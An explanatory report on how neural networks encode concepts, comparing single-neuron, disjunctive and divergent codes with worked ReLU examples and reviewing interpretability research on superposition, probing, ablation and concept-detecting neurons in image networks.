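# How neural networks encode concepts: in one neuron, in several alternative neurons, or in shared neurons read differently downstream

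## Neurons, concepts and what it means to encode one

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between neurons, but engineers don't decide what each neuron represents. A trained network can still distinguish a dog from a cat or finish a sentence about Paris, so its activity must contain information about dogs and Paris. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour, try to find where that information is and what form it takes. A concept such as "dog" might have one neuron to itself, or several neurons, any one of which is enough to signal it. Or it might share its neurons with other concepts, and later parts of the network might combine the outputs of those neurons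 in different ways to identify each concept.

### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The output a is the neuron's activation. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1. The inputs (1, 0) give a total of 1, so the activation is 1. The inputs (1, 2) give a total of −1, so the activation is 0. The weights describe a pattern, and the bias sets how closely the input must match that pattern before the neuron turns on.

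A layer is a set of neurons that receive the same inputs. The activations of its d neurons form a vector, which is a point in a d-dimensional space with one axis for each neuron. A downstream unit (a later neuron or an output of the network) computes its own weighted sum of those activations. Activity in a neuron with a large positive weight pushes the downstream unit up, activity in one with a negative weight pushes it down, and activity in one with a weight near zero has little effect. Two downstream units can put entirely different weights on the same neurons.

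Most current language models are transformers, which complicate the picture a little. Each transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which holds neurons of the kind just described. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the MLP receives a vector h and computes

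W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Each row of the matrix W₁ holds one neuron's input weights, and each column of W₂ holds one neuron's output weights, the direction in which that neuron shifts the result when it is active. The layer then adds this result to h instead of replacing h with it. After many layers, h is the sum of the word's original encoding and the outputs of every attention module and MLP so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Its coordinates are not neurons, even though they look like activations, because no nonlinear function has been applied to each one separately.

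### Why a single neuron might mean something

A single neuron may not mean anything by itself. A layer's activity is a point in a space where each neuron is an axis, but the same point can be described using other axes, and the meaningful directions might just as well be ones that combine all the neurons.

ReLU gives a layer what is usually called a privileged basis, meaning that the neuron axes are special to the computation. Without a nonlinearity, one could rotate the layer's activation vector, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and get a network that behaves identically even though every neuron is now a blend of the old ones. The original neurons would then have no special role. With ReLU, the rotation changes what the network computes, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. For example, if two neurons have totals (1, −1) before the nonlinearity, ReLU turns these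 into (1, 0), and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71). Rotating before applying ReLU instead gives roughly (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

A privileged basis makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons. If a property lies along one neuron's axis, a nonlinearity applied to each neuron separately can set weak or negative evidence for that property to zero without affecting anything else. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) report that researchers usually credit such nonlinearities for the existence of interpretable neurons, and they add a more formal argument for the same conclusion. Neurons are therefore good candidates for carrying meaning, but experiments are needed to establish whether any particular neuron has one clear meaning.

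In theory, the residual stream has no privileged axes. Every component reads from it and writes to it through a matrix of weights, so one can rotate the stream, adjust all the matrices to match, and recover the same function. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, note that large transformers have a few residual coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than the rest, whereas a feature pointing in an arbitrary direction should be spread thinly over all of them. In their own model, with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers. They then trained versions with a fixed random rotation between the stream and every component that used it. These models learned just as well, and the outliers disappeared from the stream, so transformers evidently do not need special residual axes.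 They provisionally attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight individually and so treats the coordinate axes as special. A follow-up posted on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, having found no privileged residual axes in a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

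*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that the symmetry is only approximate in many models, because biases and the common normalisation step LayerNorm depend on the chosen coordinates. Still, if training produces an outlier coordinate, that is no reason to expect it to encode a concept. It makes sense to look for concepts in directions in the residual stream, and also in individual neurons in an MLP's hidden layer.

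### Concepts, features and shared neurons

In this report, a concept is a property people can name, such as "contains a dog" or "is written in French", and one can treat it as the set of inputs that have the property. Barez and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any reusable unit of information, even if people have no words for it. The narrower definition is practical because people can sort inputs by whether they have the property, but a network may group inputs differently. It therefore helps to reserve the word "feature" for a property that the network itself represents, whether or not it matches a human concept, though many papers use "feature" for both.

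Many neurons do not match any single concept. A polysemantic neuron responds to several concepts that seem unrelated, such as a neuron in an image network that is active for some pictures of cars and some of cats. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. A space of d dimensions has at most d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018, *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*). When features share neurons in this way, reading one also picks up some of the others, an error called interference. If two features of equal strength lie at 80 degrees to each other, a unit that reads along one direction also picks up about 17 per cent of the other.

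Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but they can also have other causes. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

To separate mixed features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary. These units are called latents to distinguish them from the original network's neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the same activations can be decomposed in more than one way. A latent with a clear interpretation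 is therefore a hypothesis about what the network represents.

### Correlating, decoding and using

"This neuron encodes dogs" can be a claim about correlation, about decoding or about use, and papers slide between them easily.

A neuron correlates with a concept if its activation tends to differ between inputs that have the concept and inputs that do not. A labelled set of inputs is enough to show this, but correlation is a very permissive standard for representation. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges would also represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a patch of texture, all at once.

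Decoding concerns what someone could recover from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard tool, a probe, as a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal representations. Most probes are linear. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, so if it succeeds, a downstream unit *could* pick up the concept in a single step. Some information is present but can't be recovered this way. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but no simple linear readout recovers it, so the brain has to process them further. Decoding also doesn't require any individual neuron to be selective. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which the details of an animal's task could still be decoded from the population after researchers excluded the individually selective cells.

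For the network to use those neurons, what it later does with the concept must causally depend on them. The basic test is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a neuron's activation with zero or its average and checks what changes downstream. If ablating a supposed dog neuron doesn't make the network worse at recognising dogs, that result at least needs explaining.

Probes can often decode information that a network does not use, so successful decoding does not establish use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks trained on a synthetic task alongside a property that was pure noise with respect to that task. Probes still recovered the property well above chance. In smaller networks, task accuracy held steady but the probes did worse, which suggests that spare capacity had been carrying the irrelevant information. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested use more directly with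 "amnesic probing", in which they removed the information a probe had found and measured the effect on behaviour. They found, as *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises it, that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the information matters to the task.

Activations can also affect a network's answer where probes find little information about the concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the representation belonging to the objects, but replacing those parts with activations from a different image did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

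Baker and colleagues decline to say which of these standards is right for "representation", because different research projects need different ones. Deciding whether a concept is encoded in one neuron, several alternative neurons or shared neurons requires the strictest standard, under which neurons encode a concept in the full sense only if downstream units use their activity. These arrangements differ in how downstream units treat the neurons, and neither a correlation nor a probe examines any of the network's own downstream units.

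Philosophers have reasonably objected to including use in the definition. Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for representation, one of which is that the system must use the information to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that tying representation to particular tasks makes claims about it much less general. Losing that generality seems acceptable here, provided that we specify which behaviour a claim about encoding concerns. For example, a neuron might matter when a network names the animal in a photograph but not when it describes the colours.

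Ablation also has limits. It can show that a neuron matters without showing what the neuron does, and Hu and colleagues note that when researchers knock out attention heads in language models, later components partly compensate. To explain how a neuron contributes to a particular behaviour, researchers try to trace a circuit, the subset of units and connections that produces that behaviour. This includes finding which downstream units read the neuron and with what weights.

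### Grandmother cells and distributed representations

Neuroscientists were debating whether single cells encode concepts long before language models existed. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" neurons, each sensitive to something as complex as a face or a hand. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin, at MIT, told his students a tall tale about a surgeon who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and destroys them in a patient, who can then no longer recall his own. The surgeon moves on to grandmother cells, which gave such neurons their name. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) recounts this history and contrasts these cells with ensemble coding, in which only the pattern across many cells identifies the grandmother. Most recordings fall between the two. Gross and colleagues found cells in monkeys that favour faces, but even the most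 selective usually respond to several faces. The human "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Cells in the same region, the medial temporal lobe, respond on average to 1–3% of the pictures shown, and *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* infers that a small assembly of cells encodes each concept, an arrangement known as sparse coding.

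Connectionists, who modelled the mind with artificial networks, had the same argument in terms closer to today's. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local if each entity has one unit, and distributed if each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps to represent many entities. They favoured distributed representations because these generalise without an added mechanism. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the weights from the units active for "chimpanzee", it also partly learns that gorillas like onions, because the two patterns overlap. When the items are unrelated, this effect is unwanted, and they called it interference. They also acknowledged that the line between the two schemes is hard to draw. Part of the difficulty is that the contrast combines the question of how many neurons represent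 a concept with the question of how many concepts a neuron represents. Lettvin's patient, for example, had 18,000 neurons for a single concept, and each of them represented only that concept.

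## The three ways of encoding a concept, defined and compared

The terms "local" and "distributed" both poorly describe the neurons in Lettvin's story. Spratling (2005) argued in *Local versus distributed*, a short commentary on the debate in neuroscience, that the two terms are poor descriptions of neural codes and that a better taxonomy might resolve some of the disputes. A more precise description of a code specifies which inputs activate each neuron and how downstream units combine the neurons.

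### Active sets and readers

Let C be the set of inputs that have a concept, and let Aᵢ be the set of inputs on which neuron i is active. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also compare concepts and neurons as sets of inputs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. The activation of neuron i is hᵢ, and a reader of a concept is a downstream unit that responds to it.

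In a single-neuron code, one neuron is active on nearly every input in C and on almost nothing else, so its active set approximately matches the concept (A₁ ≈ C). Downstream parts of the network that use the concept rely on that neuron.

In a disjunctive code, the union of several neurons' active sets matches the concept: A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ ≈ C. Each neuron is active almost only on inputs that have the concept, so activity in any of them is good evidence for it. The reader has a positive weight on each neuron and a bias that lets any one of them activate it, as in ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₖ).

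In a divergent code, each neuron is active for several concepts, so neither one neuron's active set nor a union of these sets matches C. A downstream unit has to combine the activations of several neurons to detect the concept. Different downstream units weight the same neurons differently and therefore respond to different concepts.

These are working definitions. "Disjunctive" and "divergent" are not established names for these two codes, and researchers usually discuss similar arrangements as redundancy, feature splitting, polysemanticity or superposition.

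The definitions have to mention readers because two different codes can have identical active sets. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 each have activation 1 on photographs that contain a dog and 0 on all others. The reader ReLU(h₁ + h₂) outputs 2 for a dog and still outputs 1 if one of the neurons is ablated, so either neuron is enough and the code is disjunctive. The reader ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) outputs 1 for a dog but 0 if one of the neurons is ablated, so it needs both. In an intact network, both readers respond to every dog and to nothing else, so they can be distinguished only by checking the bias or ablating a neuron.

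In *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, Spratling and Johnson (2004) made a similar argument about brains. In ASCII, a standard binary code for text, a given bit is on for many characters, just as a grandmother cell is active for many views of one person. Both respond selectively to a range of stimuli, so they concluded that response properties alone cannot show whether a code is local or distributed. Counting active neurons cannot show this either. A network with one neuron per letter has one active neuron for a single letter and two for a pair, but it encodes letters the same way in both cases.

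### Variants of disjunctive and divergent codes

Each neuron in a disjunctive code can cover part of the concept. One might be active for spaniels, another for terriers, and so on until they cover all dogs. Sometimes a network has to divide a concept this way. A ReLU neuron is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of its inputs, so if its only input is a temperature x, it can detect temperatures above a limit or below one, but not both. If "dangerous" means above 40 degrees or below −20, no single neuron of this kind can match the concept, but ReLU(x − 40) and ReLU(−x − 20) each cover one case, and a downstream neuron that adds them can respond to both.

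Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) looks much like a division of cases. In a larger SAE, several specific latents often replace one broad latent from a smaller SAE. Zhang and colleagues describe the broad latent's active set as roughly the union of the specific latents' active sets, which barely overlap. They note that this is consistent with the sparsity that SAE training enforces, since latents that overlapped heavily would often be active together. Ordinary training may not enforce such sparsity on a network's own neurons, so conclusions about latents may not apply to neurons.

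The alternative is duplication, in which each neuron covers nearly the whole concept. Spratling and Johnson give the example of two neurons with identical input weights, which one might regard as a local code made more robust by redundancy. They point out that this code would count as distributed if a distributed code were defined as one with several active neurons. It seems more natural to say that each neuron could encode the concept alone. Partial overlap is possible too, so the two variants are ends of a range. At one end, a network that loses its spaniel neuron may stop recognising spaniels, while at the other, a network that loses one of two duplicates may behave almost as before.

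Divergent codes also have two variants. In one, different concepts are read from shared neurons. Suppose neuron 1 is active for cats and cars, and neuron 2 for cars and boats. Then three simple readers can each pick out one concept, provided that only one is present at a time:

- cat: ReLU(h₁ − h₂)
- car: ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)
- boat: ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

Neuron 2 counts as evidence for a car in one downstream unit and as evidence against a cat in another. Without specifying which unit is reading it, we can say at best that neuron 2 means "cars or boats".

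In the other variant, different units read the same concept from different subsets of neurons. Suppose dogs activate neurons 1, 2 and 3, horses 1 and 4, birds 2 and 4, and fish 3 and 4. Both ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) and ReLU(h₂ + h₃ − 1) respond only to dogs. Removing neuron 1 stops the first unit from responding but doesn't affect the second. If the first unit helps the network name the animal and the second helps it describe the animal's behaviour, the network could then fail to name dogs but still describe their behaviour. An experiment that measured only the description would miss neuron 1's role.

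### Six concepts in four neurons

A slightly larger example shows what sharing gains and what it costs. Four neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), can form six different pairs. Assign one concept to each pair, so that concept {1,2} turns on neurons 1 and 2 and leaves the others off. Here are the responses of two possible readers when one concept is present at a time:

| Concept | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) | ReLU(h₁ + h₂) |
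|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| {1,3} | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {1,4} | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {2,4} | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {3,4} | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The reader with the bias of −1 fires only for {1,2}, and similar readers for the other pairs each pick out one of the other concepts. The "any of them" reader, which would suit a disjunctive code, fires for five of the six concepts. So finding that two neurons are always active for a concept doesn't show that either one alone signals it.

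Removing neuron 1 stops the readers for {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4} from responding, because each receives only one active input, which its bias cancels. The other three readers are unaffected. The remaining neurons still contain enough information to identify the three lost concepts. For example, only concept {1,2} now activates neuron 2 alone, so a new unit computing ReLU(h₂ − h₃ − h₄) would respond only to that concept. A probe trained after the ablation could therefore still decode it perfectly.

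The damage is so severe because each concept has only two neurons and its reader needs both. If each concept instead had ten neurons and shared at most three of them with any other concept, a reader that sums its ten neurons and subtracts 6 would output 4 for its own concept and 0 for the others. Losing one neuron would reduce the output for its own concept from 4 to 3.

Hinton and colleagues saw this kind of gradual damage in a small simulation. Their network learned arbitrary meanings for 20 three-letter words, using a middle layer of 20 units that each helped to represent many words, and reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing any one middle unit typically caused slightly more errors on several words instead of the loss of one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, 83 of which were exactly the meaning of a different word. They attributed this to the connections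 among the output units, which pushed an uncertain answer towards the nearest familiar one.

Another problem arises when two concepts are present at once. Concepts {1,2} and {3,4} together turn on all four neurons. So do {1,3} and {2,4}, and so do {1,4} and {2,3}. No downstream reader, however complicated, can distinguish these three cases, because its inputs are identical.

Graded activations help distinguish some combinations of concepts if the pattern for two concepts is the sum of their separate patterns. There is some evidence for this in real networks. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) found that an image transformer's representation of a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was close to the sum of its representations of each object alone. In the four-neuron example, {1,2} and {1,3} together would then give (2, 1, 1, 0), which no other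 pair of concepts produces. But the three combinations that use all four neurons would still give (1, 1, 1, 1). A unique pattern can also set off the wrong reader. For (2, 1, 1, 0), the reader for {2,3} computes 1 + 1 − 1 and fires, although its concept is absent.

Hinton and colleagues described the same ambiguity for dots on a plane when one group of units encodes horizontal position and another encodes vertical position. If two dots appear, two units are active in each group, and the pattern doesn't show which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. This is a version of what they called the binding problem.

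How much this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. If each of the six concepts appears independently in 1% of inputs, only about 2.5% of the inputs with at least one concept have more than one. If each appears in 20% of inputs, that share rises to about 47%. Sharing neurons therefore causes few problems when concepts are rare, but many more when they are common.

### Conjunctive codes and spread-out directions

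Each reader in the four-neuron example requires two neurons to be active together, so each is conjunctive. But "conjunctive" describes how a reader identifies one concept, while "divergent" describes how several readers share a set of neurons, and either property can occur without the other. The cat reader ReLU(h₁ − h₂) belongs to a divergent code but requires only one active neuron. Conversely, two neurons might each be active on dogs and on some background clutter that no unit reads. A dog reader that required both neurons to be active would be conjunctive, but the code would not be divergent because no unit reads a second concept from those neurons.

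In set terms, a conjunctive code matches a concept to an intersection, A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₖ, while a disjunctive code matches it to a union. Intersections are useful when a concept is surrounded by others, because each neuron can exclude some of the neighbours. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by training SAEs on clusters of two-dimensional points and treating each cluster as a concept. They scored how well latents matched concepts using F1, which has a maximum of 1 and falls when points are missed or wrongly included. For a cluster in the middle of the others, the best single ReLU latent scored 0.405, and requiring seven latents to be active together raised the score to 0.887.

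A cluster at the edge could reach a perfect score with one latent. In some SAEs, though, it also needed several latents, and combining three raised its score from 0.475 to 0.996. So a concept may need several latents only because the SAE's dictionary fits it badly.

Combinations also allow far more concepts than neurons. If each concept gets its own set of at most two neurons, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of 10 concepts for 4 neurons and 500,500 for 1,000. As they note, this only counts the available sets and doesn't guarantee that they are active on different inputs.

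A concept might instead be a direction spread over all the neurons in a layer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives a general formula for features as directions:

h ≈ c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Here h is the vector of neuron activations, wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and cᵢ is the feature's strength. Strengths are never negative, and only a few are nonzero at a time. In a single-neuron code, wᵢ lies along one axis. In the four-neuron example, the direction for {1,2} is (1, 1, 0, 0). Almost all entries of a spread-out direction are nonzero.

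If those entries are all of similar size, each of d neurons carries about 1/d of the feature's signal, so removing one of 1,000 neurons would weaken every feature by only about 0.1%. In a divergent code, by contrast, particular groups of neurons matter a great deal to particular readers. The two kinds of code have no sharp boundary, because the groups in a divergent code can grow until they include the whole layer. As the groups grow, looking at individual neurons becomes less informative.

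Features can be spread across neurons without superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that perpendicular features that don't line up with neurons make the neurons polysemantic, even though the layer has room for every feature and each can be read without interference from the others. For example, in a two-neuron layer, features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but each feature uses both neurons.

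ReLU activations are never negative, so two concepts' activation patterns in a ReLU layer can be perpendicular only if they have no active neuron in common. Any shared active neuron would add a positive amount to their dot product, which must be zero for the patterns to be perpendicular. The purely rotated case therefore fits the residual stream better than it fits a hidden layer of ReLU neurons.

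Overlapping patterns are not always superposition either. For example, three neurons can encode three concepts if each concept activates a different pair of neurons and the activations add. The strength of concept {1,2} is then exactly (h₁ + h₂ − h₃)/2, whatever the strengths of the other two. Every neuron is polysemantic, and different readers need different weights, so the code is divergent. But there are no more concepts than neurons, and suitable readers can remove the interference completely, which they could not do with six concepts in four neurons.

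### Thorpe's coloured shapes

Neuroscientists have drawn related distinctions. Thorpe (1989) compared four ways in which on-or-off neurons might represent coloured shapes. Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* (2023) used the same examples to explain how superposition relates to older ideas about distributed codes. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes.

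Thorpe's local code for four colours and four shapes has one neuron for each of the 16 combinations, such as "green square". The semi-local code has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, so it needs eight, and a green square turns on two of them. In the semi-distributed code, colours share one group of neurons and shapes share another. For example, neurons A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square. The highly distributed code gives each of the 16 coloured shapes its own pattern over four neurons, as four binary digits can represent 16 numbers.

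A layer can use different codes for different concepts. In the local code, a single neuron encodes "green square", while four neurons divide the cases of "green" among them. Those four form a disjunctive code for "green" if some downstream unit responds to any of them. Olah argues that this layer should not count as having a colour feature, even though a linear probe for colour would succeed. That seems right if nothing downstream groups the green neurons together, but less convincing if something does.

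The semi-local code uses single-neuron codes for "green" and "square" and a conjunctive code for "green square". The semi-distributed code uses divergent codes for "green" and "square". The highly distributed code is an extreme divergent code for whole coloured shapes. One reader can pick out any single coloured shape by giving a positive weight to each neuron that should be on and a negative weight to each that should be off, but Olah notes that a linear probe cannot pick out most of the individual colours or shapes.

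Olah argues that these codes differ in their use of two separate strategies, composition and superposition. Composition represents an object as a combination of independent features, such as a colour and a shape. The semi-local code uses only composition, the highly distributed code uses only superposition, and the semi-distributed code uses both. Thorpe's names for the codes suggest instead that they are steps on a single scale from local to distributed.

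The two strategies draw on the same limited set of patterns, so using more patterns for one leaves fewer for the other. Four on-or-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns. Representing n features that can occur in any combination takes 2ⁿ patterns, so four neurons can represent at most four such features. If only one item is present at a time, the same neurons can represent 16 items. The six concepts in the four-neuron example would need 64 patterns to combine freely. Even with at most two concepts present at a time, they would need 22 patterns (none, six single concepts and 15 pairs), so some pairs had to share a pattern.

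Olah points out that generalisation goes with composition, while the capacity to store more features than there are neurons goes with superposition. The common argument that credits distributed representations with both benefits therefore looks too generous. The overlap between the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas reflects features that the animals share, but in the highly distributed code for coloured shapes, an overlap may mean nothing.

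Composition also limits what a single later neuron can detect. With the local code, such a neuron can fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. With the semi-local code it can't, because its inputs for the two objects in each pair add up to the same total, the sum of its weights for black, white, circle and triangle. If both inputs in the first pair were above the threshold and both in the second were below it, the first total would have to be larger. Hinton and colleagues give the same argument for their pairs of dots, and conclude that a network sometimes needs units for particular combinations.

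### What each code predicts

Precision and recall describe how well a neuron's active set matches a concept. Precision is the share of the neuron's activating inputs that have the concept, and recall is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. In the four-neuron example, with all six concepts equally common, neuron 1 has a recall of 100% for {1,2} but a precision of one third.

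*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the same measures for probes that read only a few neurons, and its guide to interpreting the scores shows why they are not enough. High recall with low precision may mean that the neurons are polysemantic or that the model represents something more general than the chosen concept. High precision with low recall may point to a more specific feature, such as French nouns instead of French. By the definitions above, a disjunctive code that divides the cases among neurons would also produce high precision with low recall.

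Precision also depends on the data. If {1,2} were 100 times as common as each of {1,3} and {1,4}, neuron 1 would have a precision of 98% for {1,2} and might be mistaken for a dedicated neuron.

Ablating neurons and examining their outgoing weights helps distinguish the possibilities. The predictions in the table assume that readers work as in the examples, that the neurons in a divergent code are active whenever their concepts are present, and that no other part of the network makes up for the ablated neuron.

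| Code | A neuron's precision and recall for the concept | Effect of removing one neuron | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron | Both high | Readers lose the concept; other concepts are unaffected | Large weights from one neuron to the concept's readers |
| Disjunctive, dividing the cases | High precision, low recall | Readers miss the cases that the neuron covered | Several neurons have positive weights to the same readers, and any one can turn a reader on |
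| Disjunctive, duplicating | Both high, for several neurons | Little change, or a weaker response | As for divided cases |
| Divergent, different concepts | Low precision, high recall for each of several concepts | Several concepts suffer, partly or completely | Large weights to readers of different concepts, in different combinations and sometimes with opposite signs |
| Divergent, one concept read in several ways | Low precision, high recall | Some readers lose the concept while others keep it | Readers of the same concept put their weight on different subsets |
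| Conjunctive, without sharing | Low precision, high recall | Readers lose the concept; other concepts are unaffected | Several neurons have positive weights to the same readers, which need all of them |
| Direction spread over all neurons | Low precision | A very small change in every feature | Small weights from almost every neuron to every reader |

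## One neuron for one concept

To encode a concept by itself, a neuron must fire on the concept with high recall and high precision, and altering it must change what the network does with the concept. Researchers can ablate the neuron to test whether the network needs it to respond to the concept, or force it to a high value on an input without the concept to test whether that is enough to make the network behave as if the concept were there. If later units read the concept only from this neuron, ablating it should remove the network's response to the concept, and forcing it high should produce that response.

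Studies often check only one or two of these requirements, and many alter hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. As a result, there is limited evidence that any of the many neurons named after a concept meets the whole definition.

### Concept detectors in image networks

Many of the best-known candidates come from networks that classify images. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the units of several such networks with about 1,200 labelled concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. A unit in these networks applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a map of activations instead of one number. They marked the places where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5% and measured how well those places matched the labelled regions for each concept. They scored the match by intersection over union, which is the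 area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover.

They counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, which a unit with equal precision and recall could do with both just under 8%. This threshold suited their purpose of comparing networks, and they report that the ranking of networks stayed the same at other thresholds. But it is far too low to show that a unit responds to one concept and little else. When a unit passed for several concepts, they kept only the best match. One unit in the network GoogLeNet was active on both horses and dogs. The method also ignores everything below a unit's top 0.5% of activations, even though downstream units receive those weaker activations too.

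The most informative experiment in "Network Dissection" randomly rotated the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, mixing all the units together. A later layer could undo the rotation and classify images exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%. This is good evidence that training tends to align concepts with individual units, as one would expect if applying a nonlinearity to each unit separately favors such alignment. The alignment could still be loose, though, and the experiment did not test whether the network relies on any particular unit.

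*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI system that learns to match images with text. It compares them with a human neuron that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. CLIP's neuron 244 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to the text "spider". By contrast, a person detector in an older image network responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

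The neuron's recall is impressive, because recognising a subject across photographs, drawings and text is difficult. Its precision for Spider-Man is worse, because it also responds to real spiders and spider-themed icons. "A neuron for spider-related things" may well be a better description. But a good match is much easier to find if researchers choose the concept after seeing what activates the neuron, so they need to test the new description on new images. Goh and colleagues looked for an exact counterpart to the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" but did not find one. The closest was a neuron for the television series *Friends*, which also responds to her.

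### Selectivity and importance

If a neuron encodes a class of images by itself, ablating it should do more damage than ablating a less selective neuron. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in networks that classify handwritten digits, small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and larger photographs from ImageNet. They measured a unit's selectivity as

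(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Selective units were no more important than others. In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

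A polysemantic unit can score high on the index if the network has many classes. For example, suppose a unit has a mean activation of 1 on two classes and 0 on all the others. Its mean activation doesn't distinguish those two classes, yet it scores 0.8 with ten classes and 0.998 with a thousand. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index also gives a low score to a unit with a little information about every class. They got similar results with mutual information, which does count such information.

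A more serious objection is that they measured damage by overall accuracy, which hides damage to particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) made this point in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, using a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 types of place. Ablating a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss on one class out of 365 lowers the average by only about 0.06 points, so even a unit that was essential to one class would look unimportant. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, ablation lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

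Picking the worst-affected class for each unit somewhat exaggerates the typical effect, but chance can't plausibly explain a 50-point drop in the class that the unit appears to detect. These units are among the better examples of a single unit that a network depends on for something specific. They also show why a class can be the wrong concept to test. The bed unit matters to several kinds of room, so it may be fairly selective for beds without being selective for any of the 365 classes.

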